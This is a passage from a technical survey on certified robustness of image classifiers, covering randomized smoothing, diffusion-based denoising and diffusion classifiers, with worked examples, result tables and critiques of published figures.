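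Detavernier and De Bock tested whether predictions with higher robustness values are more often correct. On 11 data sets, they withheld the predictions with the lowest values and measured accuracy on the rest. For naive Bayes, with errors measured by chi-squared divergence, average accuracy rose from 82.2 per cent with a tenth of the predictions withheld to 93.1 per cent with nine tenths withheld. For generative forests with total variation distance, it rose from 84.0 to 90.5 per cent. With nine tenths withheld, three simple uncertainty measures gave the forests an accuracy of only about 81 per cent, but another, which requires retraining the model several times, gave 91.7 per cent. Detavernier and De Bock decline to name a best measure because the differences are often small and depend on the model and the share of predictions withheld.

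## Statistical guarantees from added noise for discriminative classifiers

All the certificates so far require some knowledge of the classifier's internals, such as its slopes or the ranges of its units. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image, only requires running an ordinary network, called the base classifier. It works for networks far too large for a verifier, but it takes thousands of runs per image.

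### From votes to a radius

The program adds an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier g outputs the class that the base classifier f is most likely to return under this noise. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

1. Run f on a few noisy copies, such as 100, and take the most frequent class as a guess at g's answer.
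2. Run f on a fresh and much larger set of n copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Turn the count into a lower bound p on the true probability of the class. The Clopper-Pearson interval gives the smallest probability at which this many votes or more would still occur with a chance of α, the permitted error rate.
4. If p is above 1/2, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

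The second set of copies has to be fresh because a class chosen for its high count in one sample tends to be overrepresented in that sample.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and a winning probability of 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The certified radius is slightly smaller because it uses a lower bound on the winning probability, estimated from samples. If the class wins 90,000 of 100,000 votes and α is 0.001, the lower bound is 0.897 and the certified radius is 0.63. With 900 of 1,000 votes, the bound is 0.867 and the radius is 0.56.

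This is the two-class form of the rule, which treats all the remaining votes as if they went to a single rival. The general form is

radius = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where p_A is a lower bound for the winner and p_B an upper bound for the runner-up. If the winner has a probability of 0.6 and no rival has more than 0.05, the general form gives 0.47 at σ = 0.5, while the two-class form gives only 0.13. Cohen and colleagues use the two-class form because they found that one runner-up usually takes most of the remaining votes.

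### Why the proof covers every base classifier

The noisy copies of an image x form a round cloud. If an attacker changes x by δ, the cloud moves by δ and keeps its shape. We know only that the classifier f assigns the winning class to a share p of the original cloud, and we need to know how small that share can become in the shifted cloud.

The worst possible f returns the winning class where the first cloud is dense compared with the second, and another class elsewhere. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests, the boundary of this worst classifier is a plane perpendicular to δ. On the shifted cloud, its share for the winning class is

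Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which is above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a change of length 0.4 leaves the winning class with at least 68 per cent of the votes. At length 0.64 the guaranteed share falls to 50 per cent.

The proof assumes nothing about the architecture of f, and f may even be random. It is also closely related to the proofs based on slopes. Cohen and colleagues point to a later result that the score Φ⁻¹(p), calculated with the exact probability, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The score is zero when the vote is even, so dividing it by this bound gives the same radius. Smoothing thus gives the score a known Lipschitz constant for any network, without restricting the network's layers.

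The radius is tight, meaning that it is the largest that can be certified from p alone, because the worst-case classifier could produce the same votes. For a linear base classifier, it is also the exact robust radius. The three-pixel classifier from the first section has a margin of 1.5 and a weight vector of length 3. With σ = 0.5, a noisy copy keeps its label with probability Φ(1.5/(0.5 × 3)) = Φ(1) = 0.84, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which matches the true radius of 1.5/3.

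For other base classifiers, the bound can be very loose. Suppose the input is a single number, σ is 1, and f returns class B between −0.613 and 0.613 and class A everywhere else. At an input of 0, class A has probability 0.54, so the certified radius is 0.1. But class B's probability is highest at 0, so the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere and its robust radius is infinite.

### What the certificate covers

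For one image, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α over the noise drawn for the certificate, g returns the same class after every change with L2 length below the radius. The guarantee does not cover the base network f. A tiny change to the clean image may still fool f, and f and g may disagree even on the unchanged image. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, also says that the method certifies the smoothed classifier.

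A deployed system can't run g exactly either, so it votes over a limited sample of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues make it abstain unless the leading class is clearly ahead, so the chance that it returns a class other than g's is at most α. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, voting over 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per image, with 65 per cent correct answers and 12 per cent abstentions. Voting over 10,000 copies took 15 seconds, with 69 per cent correct and 1 per cent abstentions. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may still be able to make the system abstain by bringing the vote close to even.

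The error probability also affects figures for a whole test set. Cohen and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 49 per cent at radius 0.5 on 500 ImageNet images. Their formula to account for invalid certificates lowers this to about 48.2 per cent at 99 per cent confidence. The choice of images adds more uncertainty, because the standard error for a sample of this size is 2.2 percentage points.

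### The limit set by the number of samples

Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, a finite sample cannot prove that the probability is 1. The lower bound is then α^(1/n), which caps the radius. For α = 0.001 the caps are:

| Noisy copies | Lower bound if all agree | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99312 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
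| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the certified radius than the one before. Cohen and colleagues estimate that certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 noisy copies of the input, but their formula gives about 218,000. A radius of 5σ would take 24 million.

It is therefore cheaper to reach large radii by increasing σ than by drawing more samples.

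### What more noise costs

Increasing σ raises the cap and enlarges the radius for any given vote, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical L2 length of 28, more than 40 times the radius of 0.64 in the example. An ordinary network has never seen such images, so Cohen and colleagues train the base classifier on noisy ones. Their results on CIFAR-10, in per cent, show the trade-off:

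| σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 22 | 14 |

The zeros occur because the number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies, no certified radius can exceed 0.95, however robust the smoothed classifier is.

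On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 67 per cent at σ = 0.25 to 57 per cent at 0.5 and 44 per cent at 1.0. The paper's summary table lists the certified accuracy of 19 per cent at radius 2 under σ = 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 57 per cent. This must be an error, because the largest radius that can be certified at that noise level is 1.91. The detailed results give σ = 1.0 and a clean accuracy of 44 per cent for this result. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet.

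### Why other norms are harder

For Gaussian noise, the changes that the votes alone can certify form exactly an L2 ball. Dividing its radius by √d, where d is the number of values in the image, gives the L-infinity radius. The divisor is 28 for MNIST but 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. At that size, an L2 radius of 0.64 covers L-infinity changes of only 0.0016, less than half a brightness step on the 0-to-255 scale.

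Certifying an L-infinity radius of 8/255 at this image size requires an L2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 copies, σ must then be at least 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white. The loss is smaller for norms between L2 and L-infinity. An Lp radius is smaller than the L2 radius by a factor of d^(1/2 − 1/p), about 20 for L4 at this size.

Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel can give only limited guarantees for L-infinity, although Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might give guarantees like theirs in other norms. Suppose an attacker brightens every pixel by 8/255, or 0.031. If the noise is independent across all 150,528 pixel values with a standard deviation of 0.5, whatever its distribution, the average over those values has a standard deviation of only 0.5/388 = 0.0013. The attack shifts the average by 24 times this amount. A base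 classifier that uses only average brightness could therefore label nearly all noisy copies of the original correctly and nearly all noisy copies of the altered image wrongly. This means that no rule that uses only the votes on the original can certify it against this change, even when those votes are almost all correct.

The limit is less severe if σ can grow with the resolution, and Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of pixels shrinks a 224-pixel-wide image to 56 pixels wide and divides the noise's standard deviation by four. The larger image can therefore have four times as much noise and stay equally visible, so its L2 radius can be four times as large. Shifting every pixel's brightness by the same amount also has four times the L2 length in the larger image, so the L-infinity radius stays the same instead of shrinking.

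Every L2 certificate is also an L1 certificate with the same radius, because the L2 length of a change is never greater than its L1 length.

Noise designed for L1 can do better. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes a general form of the guarantee that compares the noise distributions around the original and altered inputs, so the noise need not be Gaussian. For CIFAR-10, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists certified accuracies for uniform noise of 69.8 per cent at an L1 radius of 0.5 and 43.7 per cent at 2.0, compared with at best 60.4 and 17.0 per cent for Laplace noise.

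### Removing the noise before classifying

A network that classifies noisy images is less accurate than one that classifies clean ones. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues proposed in 2020, therefore uses one network to remove the noise from each copy and a second, an ordinary classifier, to label the result. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, so they are already trained to estimate the clean image behind a noisy one.

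Smoothing adds noise of variance σ² to the image, while a diffusion model takes an image multiplied by √a plus noise of variance 1 − a, where a depends on the step. The program therefore finds the step where (1 − a)/a = σ² and multiplies the noisy copy by √a. For σ = 0.5, this gives a = 0.8. The diffusion model uses pixel values from −1 to 1, so σ = 0.5 corresponds to σ = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the certified radius must also be halved to convert it to that scale.

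The theorem holds for any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a classifier, so the denoiser affects only the votes and not the proof. If it raises the winning probability at σ = 0.5 from 0.80 to 0.95, the radius grows from 0.42 to 0.82. A bad denoiser would produce small radii or abstentions, but the certificates would still be valid. If the program denoised the image before adding the noise, however, the certificate would apply to changes in the denoised image, and we would need to know how much the denoiser can amplify a change to the original.

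Guided denoising needs a longer proof because its later steps use the input again. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) gives such a proof using tools from differential privacy, which track how much the steps together can reveal about the input.

### One denoising step or many

Carlini and colleagues run the diffusion model only once per noisy copy, which gives a blurry but mostly faithful image. The usual procedure takes many small steps, with fresh noise at each one, and produces sharper images, but it sometimes adds details that belong to another class. Even a single step can do this when the noise is heavy, which is how they explain the method's weaker results at large radii.

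Diffusion models seem to be good at this task because they are trained on many noise levels. In a test on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, an ordinary classifier labelled 72.3 per cent of denoised images correctly when the denoiser had been trained on the full range of noise, and 60.1 per cent when the denoiser had been trained only on σ = 0.5. Pretraining the classifier on a larger data set helps less. After fine-tuning on denoised images, a network trained only on CIFAR-10 had a certified accuracy of 63.8 per cent at radius 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 85.9 per cent, compared with 65.5 and 91.2 per cent for the pretrained one.

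Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, return to multiple steps. They denoise each noisy copy 40 times, using ten steps and a different random seed each time, and label the copy by a vote over the 40 results. They too found that more steps reduced certified accuracy without this vote, but more steps improved it when the vote was included. They prove that an ideal diffusion model draws each clean image with a probability proportional to how common it is and how well it fits the noisy input. This helps explain why the vote is often right, but the certified radius comes from the smoothing theorem alone.

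The ImageNet results below give certified accuracy in per cent, with the clean accuracy of the same classifier in brackets. Each entry uses the best of several noise levels for its radius.

| Method | L2 radius 0.5 | L2 radius 1.0 | L2 radius 2.0 | L2 radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, training on noise | 49 (67) | 37 (57) | 19 (44) | 12 (44) |
| Carlini and colleagues, one denoising step | 71.1 (82.8) | 54.3 (77.1) | 29.5 (60.0) | 13.1 (60.0) |
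| DensePure, repeated denoising | 77.8 (84.0) | 67.0 (80.2) | 42.2 (67.8) | 25.8 (67.8) |

The last two methods use a classifier pretrained on a larger collection of images, so their lead over the first is not due to denoising alone. When Xiao and colleagues reran the one-step method, they obtained 59.8 per cent at radius 1.0, over five points more than Carlini and colleagues reported. Compared with the rerun, repeated denoising adds about 7 points at this radius instead of 13. LipNeXt, whose certificates are deterministic, reaches 22.4 per cent at radius 1.0 but needs only one run per image.

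Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, look for an improvement that needs less computation. They denoise each copy once, make several versions of the result by adding smaller amounts of noise, and average the predictions that a classifier trained on noisy images makes on these versions. They report that this raises the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.5 from 36.0 to 53.0 per cent. Their introduction also gives 48.2 per cent at radius 1.0. Certified accuracy never rises with the radius, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

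Classifying more and denoising less saves computing time because denoising is much slower. Zhang and colleagues measured 553 seconds to denoise 10,000 copies of one ImageNet image with a single step per copy, and 11 seconds to classify them. At that speed, DensePure's 400 steps per copy would take about 61 hours per certified image. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires heavy computation and report useful results with 10 repetitions of two steps. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues process 825 copies per second, so a certificate from 100,000 copies takes about two minutes.

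### Choosing the noise for each image

Recent work tries to avoid the trade-off that comes from using one σ for all images. The σ that gives the larger radius can differ from image to image. For example, an image with a winning probability of 0.999 at σ = 0.25 and 0.80 at σ = 0.5 would have radii of 0.77 and 0.42, respectively. Another image, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97 at the same two noise levels, would have radii of 0.58 and 0.94.

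Simply choosing the better σ for each image would invalidate the proof, because a small change to the image might also change the choice. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the certificate remains valid if σ stays constant within the certified radius. The method uses one smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify that choice, and a second to choose and certify the label. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, so if the choice of σ is certified up to 0.8 and the label up to 0.6, the image has a certified radius of 0.6. The error probabilities of the two stages add up, so each stage gets half of the permitted α.

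On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report relative gains of 15.6, 20.0 and 15.7 per cent over earlier variable-noise methods, at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. A relative gain of 20 per cent would raise certified accuracy from 40 to 48 per cent. On ImageNet they report advantages of 8.6, 17.1 and 9.1 per cent at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The second smoothing stage adds about 60 per cent to the computation at inference. Their classifiers also use a diffusion model as a one-step denoiser, and Sun and colleagues say such denoisers give the best certified accuracies at small radii.

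*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims to reduce the number of runs by replacing much of the sampling with a calculation of how noise passes through a locally linear approximation of the network. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and nearly ten times the certification speed. It describes the certificates as statistically sound, but the smoothing theorem requires a lower bound on the real network's winning probability, so a strict proof also has to account for the approximation error.

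*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes computing the computationally intensive certificates for fewer inputs and accepting a marginal guarantee for the rest. A marginal guarantee limits the average error rate over inputs from the same distribution. It can hold even if the certificates for one unusual kind of image are often wrong, so it is weaker than a guarantee for each image.

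## Diffusion models as certified generative classifiers

In denoise-then-classify methods, a diffusion model removes the noise and a discriminative network assigns the label. A diffusion model trained with class labels can also assign the label without a separate network. This diffusion classifier denoises the image under each label and returns the label that gives the best reconstruction. It is a generative classifier like ABS, but it also works well on photographs.

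Chen, Dong and colleagues, in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, built a generative classifier from an existing diffusion model, and it did well in attack experiments. A stronger attack might still break it, so Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, looked for proofs of robustness.

### Classifying by denoising

The network in a class-conditional diffusion model, written h below, takes a noisy image, the noise level and a class label, and estimates the clean image. To score class y for an image x, the program does the following:

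1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_t to every value of x, which gives x_t.
2. Run the network on x_t with the label y.
3. Calculate the squared distance between the network's estimate and x.
4. Average this error over random draws of the noise, and repeat for T noise levels.

The score is minus the weighted average of the errors:

score_y(x) = −(1/DT) Σ_t w_t E‖h(x_t, σ_t, y) − x‖².

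Here D is the number of values in the image. If the weights w_t are (σ_{t+1} − σ_t)/σ_{t+1}³, the sum is the ELBO for class y, apart from a constant and the factor 1/DT. Bayes' rule then turns the scores into class probabilities, assuming all classes are equally common.

Suppose a photograph of a cat gives these errors per colour value, and all three noise levels have a weight of 1:

| Noise level σ | Error with the label "cat" | Error with the label "dog" |
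|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| 1.0 | 0.030 | 0.036 |

The averages are 0.014 and 0.017, so the classifier picks "cat". The label makes no difference to the reconstruction under light noise, because the animal is still visible. Under heavy noise the network relies more on the label, so a wrong label leads to a larger error.

On 512 CIFAR-10 test images, Chen and colleagues measured 44.5 per cent accuracy with the ELBO weights, 85.8 per cent with equal weights and 94.9 per cent with the weights used to train the diffusion model, so they use the training weights. With these weights, the classifier ranks classes by a reweighted error instead of the derived bound on the likelihood, and its certificates apply to that ranking.

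Both ABS and the diffusion classifier compare the image with one reconstruction per class. ABS has a separate generator for each class and searches for the latents that produce the best match. The diffusion classifier uses one network for all classes and needs no search, because it starts from a noisy copy of the image. Its reconstructions therefore change when the image changes, so the ABS proof, which relies on distances to images that stay fixed, does not apply to it.

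If each class contained only one image, the two approaches would coincide. A perfect denoiser would return that image regardless of the noise, and the classifier would pick the class whose image is closest to the input.

### A certificate from averaging over noise

The slopes of a deep denoising network are hard to bound, but the score averages the network's errors over Gaussian noise, and such averages can only change slowly. Theorem 3.1 of Chen and colleagues uses this to bound the classifier's Lipschitz constant. The proof goes as follows:

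1. Moving x shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The average error over the cloud is an integral of the error times the Gaussian density, so we can differentiate the density instead of the network.
2. If the program clips the network's output to between 0 and 1, the error per colour value also lies between 0 and 1. Shifting the cloud then changes the average error at a rate of at most √(2/π)/σ_t.
3. The image x is also the target of the comparison. The printed proof allows another (2/√D)/σ_t for this.
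4. Adding up the noise levels limits the slope of every class score to

L = (1/T) Σ_t (w_t/σ_t) (√(2/π) + 2/√D).

5. As for any classifier whose separate class scores have a Lipschitz constant of L, the certified radius is the margin divided by 2L.

The theorem uses class probabilities, but Chen and colleagues used the version for scores in their experiments. The bound does not grow with the number of pixels. The program can only estimate the scores from samples, so the certificate has some probability of being wrong.

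For the cat, the gap between the scores is 0.003. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the bracket is 0.83 and L is about 2.2. The certified radius is 0.003/4.4, or about 0.0007. The two errors at the lightest noise level are equal, so ignoring that level does not change the gap. It does lower L to 0.83, which raises the radius to 0.0018.

The published averages show the same effect. The mean certified radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.0002 with the usual weights, 0.009 with equal weights, and 0.156 when Chen and colleagues ignored all noise levels up to 0.5. They warn that the robust radius may shrink at the same time, because the classifier then works only with very noisy images.

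They also calculate that the theorem cannot certify any radius above 0.39, even if the winning class has a probability of 1. This maximum depends on the weights, and would be 0.85 for a classifier with a single noise level of 0.5 and a weight of 1.

The theorem gives small radii because it assumes the steepest possible slope all the way from the image to the decision boundary. Randomized smoothing has a weak rule that makes the same assumption. At σ = 1, where the weak rule's maximum radius is 1.25, a winning probability of 0.99 gives a radius of 1.23. The usual rule, σΦ⁻¹(p), gives 2.33 and has no maximum, because it accounts for the probability changing more slowly near 1. Chen and colleagues did not find a similar rule for the diffusion classifier and left it to future work.

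The bound also seems far above the actual slopes. A ceiling of 0.39 corresponds to a Lipschitz constant of 1.28 for the class probabilities, but a search for steep places near CIFAR-10 test images found only slopes below 0.02. The search may have missed steeper places, so 0.02 cannot replace the bound in a proof.

The printed proof contains two errors that make the bound too small. The term for the target in step 3 should not be divided by σ_t, and the conversion from scores to probabilities requires a factor of 1/2 instead of 1/(2√2). However, the constant √(2/π) is twice as large as necessary, as the paper's appendix on smoothing shows. On CIFAR-10, this excess more than offsets both errors at every noise level up to about 5, which is five times the difference between black and white. The errors therefore matter only if higher noise levels receive much of the weight.

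### Classifying images that are already noisy

Chen and colleagues use randomized smoothing to get larger radii. This requires a base classifier that can label x_τ, a copy of the image with noise of standard deviation σ_τ. The ordinary diffusion classifier compares its reconstructions with the clean image, which the base classifier doesn't receive. The two noised diffusion classifiers solve this problem in different ways.

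The exact-posterior version uses an ELBO for the noisy copy itself. It adds further noise and measures how well the model can undo one step of it. Given the noisy copy x_τ and an even noisier version x_{t+1}, the expected image at the level t between them is

[(σ²_{t+1} − σ²_t) x_τ + (σ²_t − σ²_τ) x_{t+1}] / (σ²_{t+1} − σ²_τ).

The model has to predict this image from x_{t+1} and the label alone. Its prediction is

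[(σ²_{t+1} − σ²_t) h(x_{t+1}, σ_{t+1}, y) + σ²_t x_{t+1}] / σ²_{t+1}.

The score is minus the weighted sum of the squared differences between the expected and predicted values. Suppose the three noise variances are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and a pixel has the value 0.9 in the noisy copy and 1.2 in the noisiest version. Its expected value at the middle variance is (2/3) × 0.9 + (1/3) × 1.2 = 1.0. If the network estimates the clean pixel as 0.8 under the label "cat", the predicted value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.0, and the squared error is 0. If it estimates 0.4 under "dog", the predicted value is 0.8 and the squared error is 0.04.

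The derived weights again give poor accuracy. Chen and colleagues adjust them by the ratio between the training weights and the ELBO weights for clean images, but consider deriving the best weights infeasible.

The approximate-posterior version denoises the noisy copy once without a label and uses the result in place of the missing clean image. It then adds more noise to the copy, denoises it under each label and compares the results with that first estimate. According to Chen and colleagues, this score approximates an average over many noisy images with the same clean estimate. The classifier therefore acts like an ensemble of exact-posterior classifiers, but needs only one extra run of the network for each noisy copy.

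The rest is standard smoothing, with a permitted error probability of 0.1 per cent per image.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues tested 512 images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent at four L2 radii, with clean accuracy in brackets. "Levels" is the number of noise levels used to score each copy. The last column shows whether the classifier was trained on extra images.

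| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on noise | 61.0 (75.0) | 43.0 (75.0) | 32.0 (65.0) | 23.0 (65.0) | no |
| Ensemble trained on noise | 70.6 (83.4) | 60.4 (76.8) | 52.4 (71.6) | 38.8 (73.0) | no |
| One-step denoising, then a network | 73.8 (88.0) | 56.2 (88.0) | 41.6 (88.0) | 31.0 (74.2) | yes |
| DensePure | 76.6 (87.6) | 64.6 (87.6) | 50.4 (87.6) | 37.4 (73.6) | yes |
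| Exact posterior, 100 levels | 77.4 (89.1) | 60.0 (89.1) | 35.7 (89.1) | 24.4 (74.8) | no |
| Approximate posterior, 100 levels | 80.7 (89.5) | 68.8 (89.5) | 50.8 (89.5) | 35.2 (76.2) | no |
| Approximate posterior, 1,000 levels | 82.2 (91.2) | 70.7 (91.2) | 54.5 (91.2) | 38.2 (77.3) | no |

The approximate-posterior classifier with 1,000 levels leads at the first three radii, where Chen and colleagues report that it beats DensePure by 5.6, 6.1 and 4.1 percentage points. At radius 0.75, it leads the ensemble trained on noise by only 2.1 points, and at radius 1.0 the ensemble is ahead by 0.6 points. With 512 images, the standard error of each figure is about two points, so neither difference from the ensemble is reliable.

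The comparison is unequal in several ways, some of which put the diffusion classifier at a disadvantage. One-step denoising and DensePure use classifiers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs, while the diffusion classifier uses no images beyond CIFAR-10. The earlier methods also use 100,000 noisy copies of each image instead of 10,000. At σ = 0.25, certifying a radius of 0.75 allows at most 3 votes against the winning class with 10,000 copies and about 100 with 100,000 copies, which is roughly three times as large a share of the votes.

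Other differences favour the diffusion classifier. At radius 0.5, it leads one-step denoising by 14.5 points in the table. But it leads the pretrained network that Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned on denoised images by only 5.2 points, and their fine-tuned network trained only on CIFAR-10 by 6.9 points. The table also omits DiffSmooth by Zhang and colleagues, although the paper cites it.

Fine-tuning helps because denoised images differ from the clean images an ordinary network has learned to classify. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports large gains from making the network robust to this difference. In *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024), fine-tuning at σ = 0.5 raised the certified accuracy of a residual network with only 1.7 million parameters from 30.9 to 38.3 per cent at radius 1.0,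 about the same as the diffusion classifier's 38.2. A vision transformer with 86 million parameters reached 40.3 per cent. The diffusion classifier therefore has an advantage only at smaller radii.

A better diffusion model does not seem to explain the results. Chen and colleagues reran one-step denoising with a large residual network and the diffusion model from their own experiments. They obtained 76.6, 59.8 and 41.0 per cent at the first three radii, all within four points of the figures in the table.

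### ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels

For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues shrank the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels because, they write, no class-conditional diffusion model was available at 256 by 256. They tested the approximate-posterior classifier on 512 images with 1,000 noisy copies each, and list these certified accuracies, again with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
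|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on noise | 37.3 (45.5) | 26.6 (45.5) | 20.9 (37.0) | 15.1 (37.0) |
| One-step denoising, then a network | 37.5 (41.1) | 30.7 (39.4) | 24.6 (39.4) | 21.7 (39.4) |
| DensePure | 35.4 (37.7) | 29.3 (37.7) | 26.0 (37.7) | 18.6 (37.7) |
| Approximate posterior | 46.3 (54.4) | 38.3 (54.4) | 35.2 (43.5) | 32.8 (43.5) |

The lead is larger here than on CIFAR-10, although the rival methods again used ten times as many noisy copies. But the rivals performed far below their best. Chen and colleagues retrained them without extra data and with ResNet-50, an older and fairly small network. For the two denoising methods, they shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged it again before classification. DensePure certifies 29.3 per cent at radius 0.5 here, compared with 77.8 per cent when it uses full-size images and a large pretrained classifier. The experiment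 supports the diffusion classifier for small images without extra data, but it cannot show which method is best on ImageNet in general.

Certified radii for images of this size are not directly comparable with those for larger images. An L2 change of 1.0 spread evenly over the image moves each colour value by 2.3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale at this size, but by only 0.7 steps at 224 by 224 pixels.

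### Up to a billion network runs per image

A certificate needs one run of the network for every combination of noisy copy, noise level and class. For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues report a total of 100 million runs per image with 100 noise levels and a billion with 1,000. Their settings give a tenth of those totals, since 10,000 copies × 1,000 levels × 10 classes is 100 million. Their figure of 400 million for DensePure also appears to be ten times too high, so the ratio between the methods is probably right. The version with 100 levels takes a quarter as many runs as DensePure, while the version with 1,000 levels, which has the best results, takes two and a half times as many as DensePure.

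One way to reduce the computation is to use the same noisy images for every class. Some draws of the noise make an image harder to reconstruct under any label, and if all classes share the draw, most of this extra error cancels out when the classifier compares the classes. With this technique, 8 noise levels were enough to maintain clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, although the certified results used 100 or 1,000.

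The second technique, called sift-and-refine, tests all classes at a few noise levels, discards those whose error exceeds the lowest error by a set threshold, and tests the rest more closely. Without sifting, one ImageNet certificate would take about 35 days on a single RTX 3090 graphics card. Sifting reduces this to about 28 hours, so certifying all 512 test images would take more than a year and a half on one card.

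With 10,000 noisy copies, Chen and colleagues' method would take about a million seconds, compared with about 300,000 for DensePure. They call their method more efficient, but they compare its time for 1,000 copies with DensePure's calculated time for 10,000. They acknowledge that the computing time rules out most real applications and that the benefits are mainly theoretical.

Diffusion models that generate images in very few steps are poorly suited to classification. Chen and colleagues found that these models determine an image's class under heavy noise and only add detail under light noise. Their reconstructions under light noise are almost the same for every label, while under heavy noise too little of the input remains to classify it accurately.

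### Where the proof comes from

The large certified radii come from the smoothing theorem, which holds for any base classifier. The noised ELBOs, Bayes' rule and the sifting threshold affect only the base classifier's votes, as the denoiser does in denoise-then-classify methods. The generative model therefore contributes accuracy on noisy images but is not part of the proof.

Theorem 3.1 also holds without a good model of the data, because its proof requires only that the network's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and that the score averages over Gaussian noise. A network with random weights and clipped outputs meets both conditions, although the gaps between its scores would be useless for classification. The proof for ABS, by contrast, uses the images that each class can generate.

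The certificates also apply to different classifiers. The 70.7 per cent certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is for the smoothed approximate-posterior classifier. Chen and colleagues prefer the ordinary diffusion classifier for practical use, since it can also use lightly noised images, and they expect it to be more robust. Their only certificates for it are the small radii from Theorem 3.1.

The results also suggest that choosing labels with a generative model is not enough to raise certified accuracy. When Chen and colleagues denoised each copy before applying the ordinary diffusion classifier, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 53.1 per cent, below the 56.2 per cent listed for one-step denoising with a discriminative network. The exact-posterior classifier reached 60.0 per cent and the approximate-posterior one 68.8 per cent with 100 levels. How the diffusion model handles the noisy copy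 seems to matter more than whether the final classifier is generative.

A future smoothing proof could still use the diffusion classifier's structure. The worst case in the smoothing theorem is a base classifier that switches abruptly between classes. A classifier with a known Lipschitz constant cannot do this, so Chen and colleagues point out that its smoothed version should have a larger certified radius. They found no formula for the gain, but it can be calculated numerically. If the base classifier has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and σ is 1, the steepest possible slope of the smoothed probability falls by only 4 per cent, from 0.399 to 0.383. The proof would also have to average class probabilities rather than votes, because the votes in the published experiments still switch abruptly.

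### Faster and alternative methods

Some later methods reduce the computation needed for diffusion classifiers or for smoothing in general. *Just Leaf It* (2024) arranges the classes in a tree and discards branches early. In its ImageNet tests, one setting took 980 seconds and slightly raised accuracy, while another took 650 seconds and lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. These times are for ordinary classification, and a smoothing certificate would require repeating it on thousands of noisy copies of the input.

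*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) trains a model to connect noisy images with their clean originals, so it can label each noisy copy in one run. A diffusion classifier with 100 noise levels and ten classes needs about 1,000 runs to label one copy.

*RRISE* (2026) avoids most of the sampling when it certifies a new image. It trains a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the winning class and its probability under noise. It then measures the surrogate's errors on a set of calibration images and subtracts a safety allowance from each new predicted probability. At σ = 0.5, a predicted probability of 0.95 and an allowance of 0.03 give a radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.92) = 0.70.

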